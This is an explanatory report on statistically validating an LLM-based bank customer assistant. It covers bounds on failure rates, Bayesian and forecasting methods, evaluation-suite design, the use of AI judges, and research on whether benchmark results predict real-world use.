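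Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 10 versions and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 3,000 conversations provide about as much information as 3,000/3.7, or 810, independent ones. By the rule of three, a clean result gives an upper bound of about 0.37 percent on the failure rate, nearly four times the bank's limit.

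Kaur cautions that the design effect is only an approximation and advises against putting the reduced sample size into the exact formula. A better method is a beta-binomial model, which gives each scenario its own failure rate and describes how those rates vary. With the same correlation, the bound for a clean result is about 0.23 percent, which is lower than the design effect gives but still more than twice the limit.

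The bank can't estimate the correlation from a clean test, because every result is the same. It has to use earlier tests that included failures, or assume a high correlation to be safe. In the worst case, all versions of a scenario pass or fail together, so the bank has only 300 independent tests and an upper bound of 1 percent on the failure rate. Drawing 3,000 separate conversations would avoid the problem.

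Sampling several replies to each prompt raises a similar difficulty. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's published description of its Claude 2 model. Testers sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had led to a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. This puts the share of prompts that can lead to such a reply between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. But the risk to users depends on the share of replies that are harmful, which nobody can calculate because the published numbers don't include how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful.

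A bound also applies only to the exact application the bank tested. If the bank rewrites the instructions to fix a failure, it has a new system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. The bank therefore needs to test again, and to use new conversations, because an assistant adjusted to pass the old ones may do no better on others.

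### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

It is practical to test a limit of 1 in 1,000. A person can judge the 3,000 conversations needed in 250 hours, at five minutes each. For a limit of 1 in a million, the bank would need 3 million clean conversations. That is five years of the assistant's traffic, and judging it would take one person about 125 working years.

Aircraft engineers met this problem much earlier. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini calculate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) worked out how long it would take to test a similar requirement, a failure probability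 of 1 in a billion for a 10-hour flight. The average time to the first failure would be 10 billion hours, so testing would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Finding and fixing faults during the test does not shorten it enough. Each repair should make the software more reliable, and engineers use reliability-growth models to project the improvement. But the faults that appear most often tend to be fixed first, and the remaining ones take longer to find. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, almost 12 times as much testing increased the expected time to the next failure by a factor of less than four. Butler and Finelli projected that engineers would have to remove 23 faults from one experimental program to meet the aircraft requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

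They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 days. An AI system that responds to text is closer to this exception than a flight computer is, because a bank can run thousands of simulated conversations at once. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had already made much longer tests feasible for other software. As a result, doubts about whether the test set-up was realistic and judged the outputs correctly had become more important than the number of tests. For example, if an AI judge misses half of the assistant's errors, even 3 million clean results support an error-rate bound no tighter than 2 in a million.

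Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed limits, such as 1 in 10,000, that others had attributed to them. They think the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing someone will pay for.

### Adding evidence from before the test

A bank can reduce the number of tests it needs by taking into account what it knew beforehand. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor describes that knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But a complete prior requires a probability for every possible rate, which few assessors can justify. When a test finds no failures, the probabilities they make up can determine the answer.

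*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000." Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

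For a clean test, the least favourable prior puts the 90 percent on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10 percent on a rate just above the bank's limit of 1 in 1,000. The odds that the assistant meets the limit start at 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1. Each clean conversation multiplies the odds by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, so the bank needs about 830 of them instead of 3,000. If it starts with only 10 percent confidence, it needs about 5,700. In Zhao and colleagues' main example, the standard method requires 275 million miles without a death to show that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The requirement falls to 69 million miles with 90 percent prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, and rises to 476 million with 10 percent.

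So the saving depends on a strong prior, which the bank would struggle to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify, or on the record of similar systems. The assistant's verified permission check is evidence that it won't move money but not that it will quote the right fee, and few comparable systems have a long record. Even with a good prior, if the bank is confident only that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, no amount of clean testing will justify a lower bound under this method.

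A single failure can greatly increase the amount of testing needed. To show that the cars' death rate is at most about 4 per billion miles with the stronger prior, Zhao and colleagues' formula requires about 190 million miles if there are no deaths, but 3.9 billion if there is one. This is because, after a death, the least favourable prior is one in which a safe car is almost perfect, and such a car would hardly ever have caused that death.

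Assessors can use the same method to carry evidence from one version of a system to the next. Suppose a car is updated after completing the 69 million miles. If the assessors are certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further testing. If they are 99 percent sure, it needs about 19 million more miles, and if they are 80 percent sure, about 170 million. The method is less useful to the bank, because a vendor that replaces its model without explanation gives the bank little reason for such confidence.

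The method is also not cautious in every respect. Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the least favourable prior for one claim is not the least favourable for another, so an assessor who reuses it may be too optimistic. They also report that small departures from independence can greatly affect the results. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) therefore includes doubt about independence in the calculation. Records that lack detail are another danger. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), the records of a vehicle's safety monitor may show that it failed but not whether it braked needlessly or missed a hazard. Even deliberately cautious use of such records can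 lead to dangerously optimistic claims. A bank that logs only "wrong answer", without noting whether the customer could lose money, might have the same problem.

### Forecasting rare failures

Testers can also measure how close the system came to failing the tests it passed. A question answered correctly in the test might still produce a wrong deadline once in 10,000 replies. If testers can read the model's probabilities, they can calculate the chance of that wrong answer without waiting for it to appear.

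Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict failures in much larger sets of questions. From the test questions most likely to produce the unwanted output, they project how the highest probability will grow as the number of questions increases. Under their rule, the logarithm of this probability shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of questions is multiplied by ten. Suppose the highest probability is 10^−6 among 100 questions and 10^−4 among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from −6 to −4, a factor of two-thirds. Among 10,000 questions it should then be about −2.7, a probability of 0.2 percent, and among 100,000 about −1.8, or 1.7 percent. In practice, the researchers fit a line through the ten highest values.

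Researchers tested the method on several Claude models with questions that sought instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all the test sizes. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the probabilities, gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time.

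A forecast within a factor of ten is useful to the bank as a warning but too rough to show that the assistant meets a limit. The method also requires a specific output to look for, such as "30 days" where the correct deadline is 60, and many vendors don't let customers look up the probability of a given output. The bank could instead sample many replies to each question, as Jones and colleagues did on a smaller scale, but this is expensive.

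The projection's main assumption is that the worst questions in use are more extreme examples of the worst ones in the test. Jones and colleagues made forecasts for sets of questions at most a thousand times larger than the test set, and always drew both sets from the same source. If a new type of card statement makes the assistant fail and no test question resembles it, the projection will miss the failure, as a plain count would.

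Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, instead predict how many replies a model will give to a prompt before an unsafe one appears. Most prompts produce no unsafe reply before the testing budget runs out, so they borrow methods from medical studies that end while some patients are still alive. For each new prompt, the method gives a minimum number of replies that should come before the first unsafe one, and testers can set the method so that this minimum holds for about 90 percent of prompts. A bank could use it to pick out questions that need a stricter filter. The guarantee holds even if the replies to one prompt depend on each other, but the prompts must be independent and come from the same source as those in use.

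### Certification by statistical bound

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators license high-risk AI systems using such bounds. A regulator would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions it covers. The developer would then use a statistical tool to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system would pass if that bound did not exceed the acceptable probability. Levy and Perl say the major regulatory frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act, call for risk to be acceptable without defining an acceptable level.

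The proposed tool, RoMA, starts with an input the system classifies correctly, such as a photo of a pedestrian. It makes many small random changes to the photo and, for each version, records the highest score the system gives to any wrong label. If these scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the tool uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong label would score highest. An extended version, gRoMA, averages the results over many photos and adds a margin of error.

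This would not work well for the assistant. A free-text answer has no list of labels with scores, and the inputs that matter are the varied questions of real customers, not small changes to a few chosen ones. Even where a language model does produce scores, Levy and Perl report that they often don't follow a normal curve when the changes are typing errors, and that the tool then can't support a formal certificate. In one such check, the tool's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, but that margin is wider than the bank's entire limit of 0.1 percentage points.

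The tool is even less suited to very low failure rates. As a proof of concept, Levy and Perl illustrate it with an automatic braking system that may fail at most once in a billion hours, but they have not certified a real system. They calculate the margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, under which the number of samples grows with the square of the precision required. For a margin of 1 in a billion at 99 percent confidence, they would need about 2.3 × 10^18 photos, even if none of them showed any chance of failure. A computer that checked a billion photos a second would take over 70 years. The simple count from the start of this section would need 4.6 billion clean tests. At the bank's limit and 95 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 1.5 million tests, while the simple count requires 3,000.

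The first half of the proposal, setting a limit in public before testing, is more useful than the tool. The organisation can't move the limit afterwards to suit the result, and someone has to take responsibility for the number of failures it allows. The bank could combine such a limit with a plain count of failures in independent conversations drawn from the operational profile. Readers of the results would need to know the number of tests, the number of failures and how closely the tests were related. Kaur looked for these figures in nine public safety documents from AI developers and found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and tests, and none with information about how the tests were related.

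## Building an evaluation suite for a stated use

An upper bound on the failure rate means little unless the test conversations resemble real ones and someone can tell which ones failed. A bank can't buy an evaluation suite that meets both conditions for its own assistant. Public benchmarks for finance cover company filings and other standard material, but none includes the bank's fee schedule. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmark scores should never be enough to approve an application. They draw on their experience of validating generative AI for financial institutions and report no experiments.

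Official guidance mostly starts from existing tests too. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, released a draft on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that such tests can't meet every objective. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, builds on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026), which doesn't cover how to write one's own tests.

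Two other documents come closer to what the bank needs. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), published by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, draws on tests of real applications by over 30 companies. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST asked in August 2026 for comments on a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own assessments. The advice on running and scoring benchmarks still applies to a suite the bank writes itself.

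### From the stated use to recognisable failures

Payzun and colleagues want an institution to define correct, incomplete and unsafe behaviour, and the cases that need a human, before it chooses any metric. Banks that start with the metric tend to measure what a machine can easily score, such as politeness, rather than what is harder to score, such as a missing condition.

The list of failures for the assistant might begin as follows. The first pass mark is the limit from the bank's stated use, and the others are invented for illustration.

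| Failure | How to recognise it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Materially wrong fee or deadline | The figure or a condition differs from the documents in force, and a customer who relied on it could lose money or miss the deadline | At most 1 in 1,000 conversations |
| Advice | The reply recommends a product or a course of action | At most 1 in 1,000 conversations |
| Missed hand-over | The documents conflict or don't cover the question, and the assistant answers anyway | At most 1 in 100 conversations that need an employee |
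| Needless hand-over | The documents contain the answer, and the assistant passes the customer to an employee | At most 1 in 20 conversations that don't need one |

The last row matters because an assistant that handed every customer to an employee would be useless but would still meet all the other pass marks.

### Choosing and weighting the cases

The old chat logs and call transcripts that supply ordinary cases often lack topic labels. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering program then groups the texts, and the bank draws cases from every group.

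Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, apply the same technique to the documents the assistant draws on. They group passages by topic, sample some from each group, and have a language model write questions about them. Some questions ask for a single fact, and others require the assistant to combine several passages. Sampling from every group makes the suite unlikely to skip a whole topic. It can't show how often the assistant fails in use, because the number of passages on a subject reflects how much the bank has written about it rather than how often customers ask about it. The questions also all have answers in the documents, whereas real customers ask about things the documents don't mention, and a model may then invent an answer. The bank therefore needs the logs to estimate a failure rate and the documents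 to check coverage.

Because the bank's limit counts conversations, each case should be a whole conversation. A fixed script of customer messages stops making sense as soon as the assistant replies in an unexpected way. A case can instead describe a customer's situation and goal, and a tester or a second AI model can play the customer. Someone also has to check the simulated customers, since an AI model may write more clearly and patiently than a person whose card has just been stolen.

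Rare situations where errors are costly need their own test cases, such as a customer who writes on the last day of the dispute period. If nobody knows how often a situation occurs, the bank should report its results separately from the overall failure rate. Deliberate attacks call for red-teaming, in which testers adapt to the system's defences.

When the bank does know the frequency, it can weight the results. Suppose disputes make up 5 percent of conversations. A random sample of 4,000 would contain only about 200 of them, too few to estimate the failure rate well on the subject where errors cost the most. The bank makes disputes half of its 4,000 tests. The assistant fails in 40 of the 2,000 dispute conversations (2 percent) and in 2 of the 2,000 others (0.1 percent).

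The raw failure rate is 42 in 4,000, or 1.05 percent, but customers will not experience that rate because they seldom ask about disputes. To estimate the rate in use, the bank multiplies each group's failure rate by its share of real conversations:

0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.195%

The assistant would fail in about 0.2 percent of conversations, or roughly 98 a month, when the limit is 50. Disputes account for half of these failures, which would use up nearly the whole limit even if no other conversation failed.

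Testing disputes so heavily barely reduces the precision of the estimated overall rate. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves an estimate, is about 0.07 percentage points, the same as in a random sample of 4,000. The standard error of the dispute rate falls from 1 percentage point to 0.3.

Failures also differ in cost. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) calculates expected loss by multiplying each outcome's probability by its cost and adding the results. If a wrong answer about a dispute costs 200 dollars on average and any other wrong answer costs 10, the assistant's errors cost about 10,500 dollars a month, and disputes account for 95 percent of that. The costs are guesses until the bank has compensated some customers, but disputes would still rank first even if the guesses were far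 off.

### Fixing the rules and hiding the cases

The bank should write down the scoring rules and pass marks before anyone runs the test, a practice researchers call preregistration. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science even recommends drafting and reviewing the results report before the model arrives.

In an experiment by Garcia-Lorite and Merino, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite depended strongly on how a question was worded. They described a borrower with an income of 60,000 euros, debt payments of 24,000 euros a year and no missed payments, and gave the model the rule that debt payments between 30 and 50 percent of income mean medium risk. The payments come to 40 percent of income, so the right answer is medium. They worded the question in five ways and ran each version 100 times at each of three levels of randomness. Asking the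 model to review the ratio did not fix the errors.

With one wording, the model had to give the category first and then explain it. In some replies it began with "High risk", worked out the ratio and then corrected itself. The model was right every time if the whole reply counts, but those replies are wrong if only the first category counts. The bank faces the same choice when a reply opens with a 30-day deadline and ends with the correct 60 days. Some customers will stop reading at the first figure, so the stricter rule seems right here, but the bank has to choose it before seeing which rule gives the better score.

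Developers also need tests while they build the assistant, but the final result can't come from cases they used to tune it. The International Network therefore recommends three separate sets. Evaluators study two to five cases closely to become familiar with the system, adjust prompts and settings on another 70 to 80 percent of the cases, and save the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final result. This rule of thumb doesn't suit the bank. If its final test needs 3,000 conversations, it would have to collect at least 10,000 in total. It makes more sense to give the developers a few hundred cases and keep most of the collection hidden from them.

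The validators should hold the hidden set. All the rewordings of one scenario must go into the same set, or the developers will have seen hidden cases in other words. When validators explain a failure to the developers, that case is no longer hidden. The validators can then move it to a regression set, which every later version has to pass, and write a new hidden case to replace it.

The vendor may also have trained its model on the questions in a public test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported in 2026 that NIST has responded with a programme that tests models on unseen data and will begin with models that handle both images and text. The bank's own cases can leak too, because they pass through the vendor's computers each time the suite runs. The bank's contract with the vendor should forbid training on them.

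### Repeating each case

Running a case once shows only one of the replies the assistant might give. Replies can still vary when the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, is set to zero. According to the International Network, a provider may process several customers' requests together, which can change the output.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, compared a shallow test with a deeper one on the same set of about 90 safety and security prompts. The shallow test took three replies to each prompt at temperature zero. The deeper one sampled each prompt repeatedly at zero and at two higher temperatures. Models with similar scores in the shallow test had substantially different failure rates in the deeper one. The higher temperatures may explain part of this, so the result doesn't isolate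 the value of repetition. But it does show that a test at temperature zero is a poor guide to an application that runs at 0.8, so the bank should test with the settings it will use.

How many repeats are worthwhile depends on where the variation comes from. With n cases and k runs of each, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

B/n + W/(nk)

where B measures how much the failure rate differs between cases and W measures how much results vary between runs of the same case. More runs shrink only the second term, while more cases shrink both. For a fixed number of runs, new cases are therefore always at least as good as repeats, apart from the work of writing them.

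NIST's *New Report* (2026) summarises a study of 22 models on three benchmarks. The study estimated how much results vary between runs of the same question and between different questions. One task was to answer questions about small tables, and another was to judge whether arguments were logically valid. A group of the models averaged about 83 percent on both. The models were more consistent across runs of the same question on the tables than on the arguments, but their success varied more between questions. Adding new questions would therefore improve the precision of the average more on the tables than on the arguments.

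The same study distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy across the population is more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when it is unclear whether they differ across the population. The bank cares about accuracy across the population because its customers will not ask the test questions.

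For the wider estimate, NIST prefers a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. If its assumptions hold, it gives narrower intervals than a plain average. With one assistant and a handful of failures, the bank has too little data to gain much from it. NIST's analysis also showed that, on one benchmark, the difficulty assigned by question writers was only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. The bank's staff are probably no better at predicting which questions the assistant will get wrong.

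The way a tester combines repeated runs can change the result more than the choice of model does. Suppose the assistant answers one question correctly in 80 percent of runs. Over five runs, the chance of at least one correct answer is 99.97 percent, and the chance of all five being correct is 33 percent. Developers often report the chance of at least one success for coding tasks, where a program can pick out the attempt that works. A bank customer gets one reply, so the right figure for the assistant is 80 percent.

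### Testing the parts and the whole

In 2025, Singapore ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) says Singapore ran the pilot because most testing work concerned foundation models, while applications can fail in more places, since they connect a model to existing data and systems. Validators can test many of these places separately.

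The validator tests the assistant's search program by marking the passage that answers each question and counting how often the search finds it. To test faithfulness, the validator supplies a passage and checks whether it supports everything in the reply. A faithful reply can still be wrong if the passage is out of date. Testing hand-overs requires questions that the documents can't answer, mixed with similar ones that they can. If the bank later lets the assistant look up balances, the tests must also cover whether it calls the right tool with the right account number, respects permissions, and handles tool errors.

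Good results for each part don't guarantee a good application. Suppose the search misses the right passage in 1 of 100 conversations, and the model misreports a correct passage in 1 of 2,000. If the model admits that it has no answer in 95 percent of the conversations where the passage is missing, the failure rate is

0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0005 = 0.1%

which just meets the limit. If it makes up an answer in half of those conversations, the rate is about 0.55 percent, more than five times the limit. The scores for search and faithfulness are identical in both cases, so the validator has to run the whole application to tell them apart.

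Whole-application tests often show that something failed but not why, and they can miss a fault that hasn't yet done harm. If a fee hasn't changed since last year, the assistant may quote it correctly from the old schedule, and the reply will pass until the fee changes. Payzun and colleagues therefore combine three levels of evidence. Black-box tests judge the reply alone. Grey-box tests add some of the application's records, such as the passages it retrieved, and would expose the old schedule. White-box tests follow every step, including tool calls, retries and hand-overs. The bank can run all three without seeing inside the vendor's model, because it owns the records of the surrounding application.

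To find the cause of a failure, Payzun and colleagues rerun the case with one part changed. If the assistant gives the right deadline once the tester inserts the correct passage by hand, the search was at fault; otherwise, the fault was in the model or its instructions. The tester can also switch the search off. If the assistant still quotes fees without any documents, it is relying on what the model learned in training, which the bank can't keep up to date.

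Bhattacharyya and colleagues fit tests like these into the older structure of bank validation. They put six reviews under conceptual soundness: the published literature on the foundation model, data quality, the model's specification (including its prompts), explainability, fairness, and comparison with alternatives. They put five under outcomes analysis: performance and repeatability, robustness, weak spots, invented facts, and offensive language. An evaluation suite mainly serves outcomes analysis, but the conceptual soundness reviews determine much of what goes into it, because a weakness that others have found in the foundation model should become a test case.

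Validators can find weak spots by grouping the test questions by meaning and looking for groups where the assistant does badly. They can look for invented facts with three automated checks. A small model can test whether the source contradicts the reply, a program can regenerate the reply several times and look for inconsistencies, or a language model can turn the reply's claims into questions and answer them afresh.

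### Rules, experts and AI judges

The suite needs a way to detect each kind of failure it tests for. An exact rule costs the least and always gives the same result for the same output. For example, a short program can check whether the fee in a reply matches the current schedule. But it may reject "two months" where the schedule says 60 days, or accept a fee that is in the schedule but belongs to a different card. Rules work best where the application produces a fixed format.

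Experts can score free text, but they disagree, and the usual measure of agreement can hide this. If two experts each flagged 3 percent of replies at random, they would still agree on 94 percent of them, because both pass nearly everything. A better measure is how often the second expert also flags the replies the first one flagged. When experts disagree, the scoring rule is often too vague, in which case the bank should rewrite it before the main test.

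An AI judge is a language model that receives the question, the reply and a written scoring guide, and returns a verdict. It can score thousands of replies in an hour. Sudjianto and colleagues object that it may share the errors of the model it judges, and that a bank would be using one model it can't explain to validate another. The bank can reduce the first problem by giving the judge the correct passage to compare with the reply, so that the judge doesn't have to supply the answer itself.

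Payzun and colleagues list 19 weaknesses of AI judges. Some matter little here, such as the tendency to favour the first of two answers, because the assistant's judge scores one answer at a time. Others could hide the failures the bank is looking for. Judges may give higher scores to replies that are long, fluent or friendly, or that cite a source, even an invented one. They may also favour models from their own family, and their verdicts can change with the wording of the guide or a new version of the judge. Payzun and colleagues recommend scoring facts separately from style, defining each score with examples, fixing the judge's version, and using judges from several vendors. If developers have tuned the assistant against one judge, the validators should use a different one.

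A panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 20 percent of failures independently, a majority vote misses about 10 percent. If all three miss the same failures, the vote still misses 20 percent, and their agreement makes the result look more reliable than it is. Payzun and colleagues send cases with strong disagreement to an expert. The bank should also send some unanimous cases, to catch mistakes the judges share.

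Sudjianto and colleagues prefer scores based on embeddings. To check whether a reply is grounded in the documents, their method compares each sentence of the reply with every retrieved sentence and keeps the highest similarity. A low value marks a sentence that the model may have invented. These scores are easier to trace than a judge's verdict, though the embedding model is also a neural network. They look unsafe for the bank's main risk, since "you have 30 days" and "you have 60 days" are very similar sentences. The alternative their method offers, a model trained to recognise whether one text follows from or contradicts another, suits deadlines better.

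Sudjianto and colleagues calibrate the score against human labels in two stages, whatever method produced it. They first fit a curve that turns each score into the probability that a person would accept the reply. They then apply conformal prediction, which uses a second set of labelled replies to decide when that probability is clear enough to act on. It labels each new reply "good", "bad" or both, and people can review the replies that get both labels. If the tester asks for 90 percent confidence, the labels will include the human verdict for at least 90 percent of replies on average.

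That average guarantees little when failures are rare. If 97 percent of replies are good, a method that always returned "good" would meet it without catching any bad replies. The bank would have to require 90 percent among the bad replies alone, and that takes a fair number of labelled failures.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If the bank knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct the failure rate. Let s be the share of real failures that the judge catches, f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags, and p the true failure rate. The judge then reports a rate of

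r = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for the true rate gives

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the judge catches 80 percent of failures, wrongly flags 2 percent of good answers, and reports a failure rate of 4 percent. The true rate is (0.04 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 2.6 percent. In 1,000 answers, about 26 are failures and the judge catches 20 or 21 of them. The rest of its 40 flags, nearly half, are false alarms.

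The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the judge's two error rates. If the judge wrongly flags 3 percent of good answers instead of 2, the true failure rate is 1.3 percent, half the first estimate. The catch rate matters less here but is harder to measure. A thousand labelled answers would contain about 26 failures, and if the judge caught 21 of them, its real catch rate could be from about 60 to 93 percent. That puts the true failure rate between 2.2 and 3.4 percent. The judge may also be less accurate on disputes than on fees, in which case the bank has to correct the failure rate for each group separately before weighting the results.

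The International Network mentions another approach, prediction-powered inference, which doesn't need the two error rates. The judge scores every answer, and people label a random subset. The tester takes the judge's failure rate over all the answers, adds the rate people found in the subset, and subtracts the judge's rate in the subset. For example, the judge might flag 4 percent of 10,000 answers. If it flags 41 in a subset of 1,000 and people find 27 failures there, the difference is −1.4 percentage points and the estimate is 2.6 percent. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

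Neither correction can show that the assistant meets its limit of 1 in 1,000. In 3,000 conversations, a judge that wrongly flags 2 percent would raise about 60 flags for a perfect assistant and 62 for one at the limit. Chance alone can raise or lower the count by 15. The bank should have a person review every flag, which removes the false alarms and takes about five hours at five minutes each.

The bank must also account for failures the judge misses. If the judge catches 80 percent of failures, the bank needs 3,000/0.8, or 3,750, conversations without a confirmed failure to support its limit. If it catches 60 percent, the bank needs 5,000. Real failures are too rare at this level to measure the catch rate, so the bank has to plant some by changing the fee or deadline in correct replies. These changes should be subtle, because a judge that spots a wrong deadline of 600 days may still miss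 one of 30 days.

### Reporting by category and worst case

Payzun and colleagues want reports to give results by category, since an overall failure rate of 0.2 percent would hide the 2 percent rate for disputes. They also want reports to include the kinds of error found and the worst individual failures. These failures are best shown as full transcripts, since one conversation in which the assistant talked a customer out of a valid dispute may matter more than a dozen wrong fees.

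The report also has to include enough detail for readers to repeat the test. The International Network wants evaluators to keep the full record of both the system and the judge, along with the model version, provider, prompts and settings. The provider matters because companies that host the same model can run it in compressed form or with a lower input limit, and these versions may perform differently.

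Splitting the results by category makes the estimate for each one less precise. If the bank divides 3,000 clean conversations equally among 20 categories, each has only 150, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 2 percent. Splitting also makes false alarms more likely. If every category has a 5 percent chance of one, the chance of at least one among 20 is 64 percent. When a category looks bad, the bank should run new conversations of that kind and base its conclusion about the category on those.

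## Experiments on whether test results carry over to use

The failure rates in a test report describe the assistant's replies to test conversations, but the bank needs to know how the assistant will behave with real customers. Several research teams have checked how well test results predict behaviour in use. Some found almost no relationship, while others forecast that behaviour fairly closely.

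### People using a model that does well alone

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest warning that test results may not carry over to use. It reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a medical problem as if it were their own, then named conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten cases and agreed on the right action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Three groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

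When the models received the full text of a case, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

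Much of the information got lost in the conversation. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, partly because participants left things out. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34 percent of these were correct. Participants had trouble picking out the right ones, and only 39 percent of the conditions in their final answers were correct. Part of the drop may be due to participants listing only 1.3 conditions on average, since a shorter list is less likely to include a correct one.

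Bean, Payne and colleagues also checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. On 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80 percent on a topic where people using them scored below 20. The researchers also had an AI model play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time, far more often than real people did, and their success on a case was unrelated to real people's success on it. Their success in choosing an action weakly predicted real people's. These relationships are rough estimates because there were only ten cases per model, but the gap in success rates is large.

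The trial ran between August and October 2024, and its percentages describe three models that newer ones have since replaced. The participants were also acting out an illness, without the stress of having one. Bean, Payne and colleagues leave open whether better models will close the gap. Their trial still undermines the assumption that a model's own performance predicts how well people perform when using it. A bank makes that assumption when it tests its assistant with simulated customers.

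The bank could run its own small trial by giving 400 people an invented card statement with a charge to dispute, letting half of them use the assistant and half use the plain search page, and then asking everyone for the deadline. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other would get it right, the trial has about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It is far too small to test a limit of 1 in 1,000, but it would show whether customers who get correct replies end up with correct beliefs, which the bank can't learn by scoring the replies. If simulated customers work through the same cases, the bank can also see how much they differ from real ones.

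### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A test can also mislead if it lacks construct validity, meaning that its questions don't measure the skill or quality it is named for. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences. About 78 percent of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. At least 27 percent took some of their questions from whatever material was easy to get, and only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

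One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it handles larger numbers. Success on the test items therefore doesn't establish that the model has the underlying skill.

The review describes how researchers designed their benchmarks up to 2024, but it can't show how far off any score is. The experts' judgements were also uncertain, since two experts reviewing the same article agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

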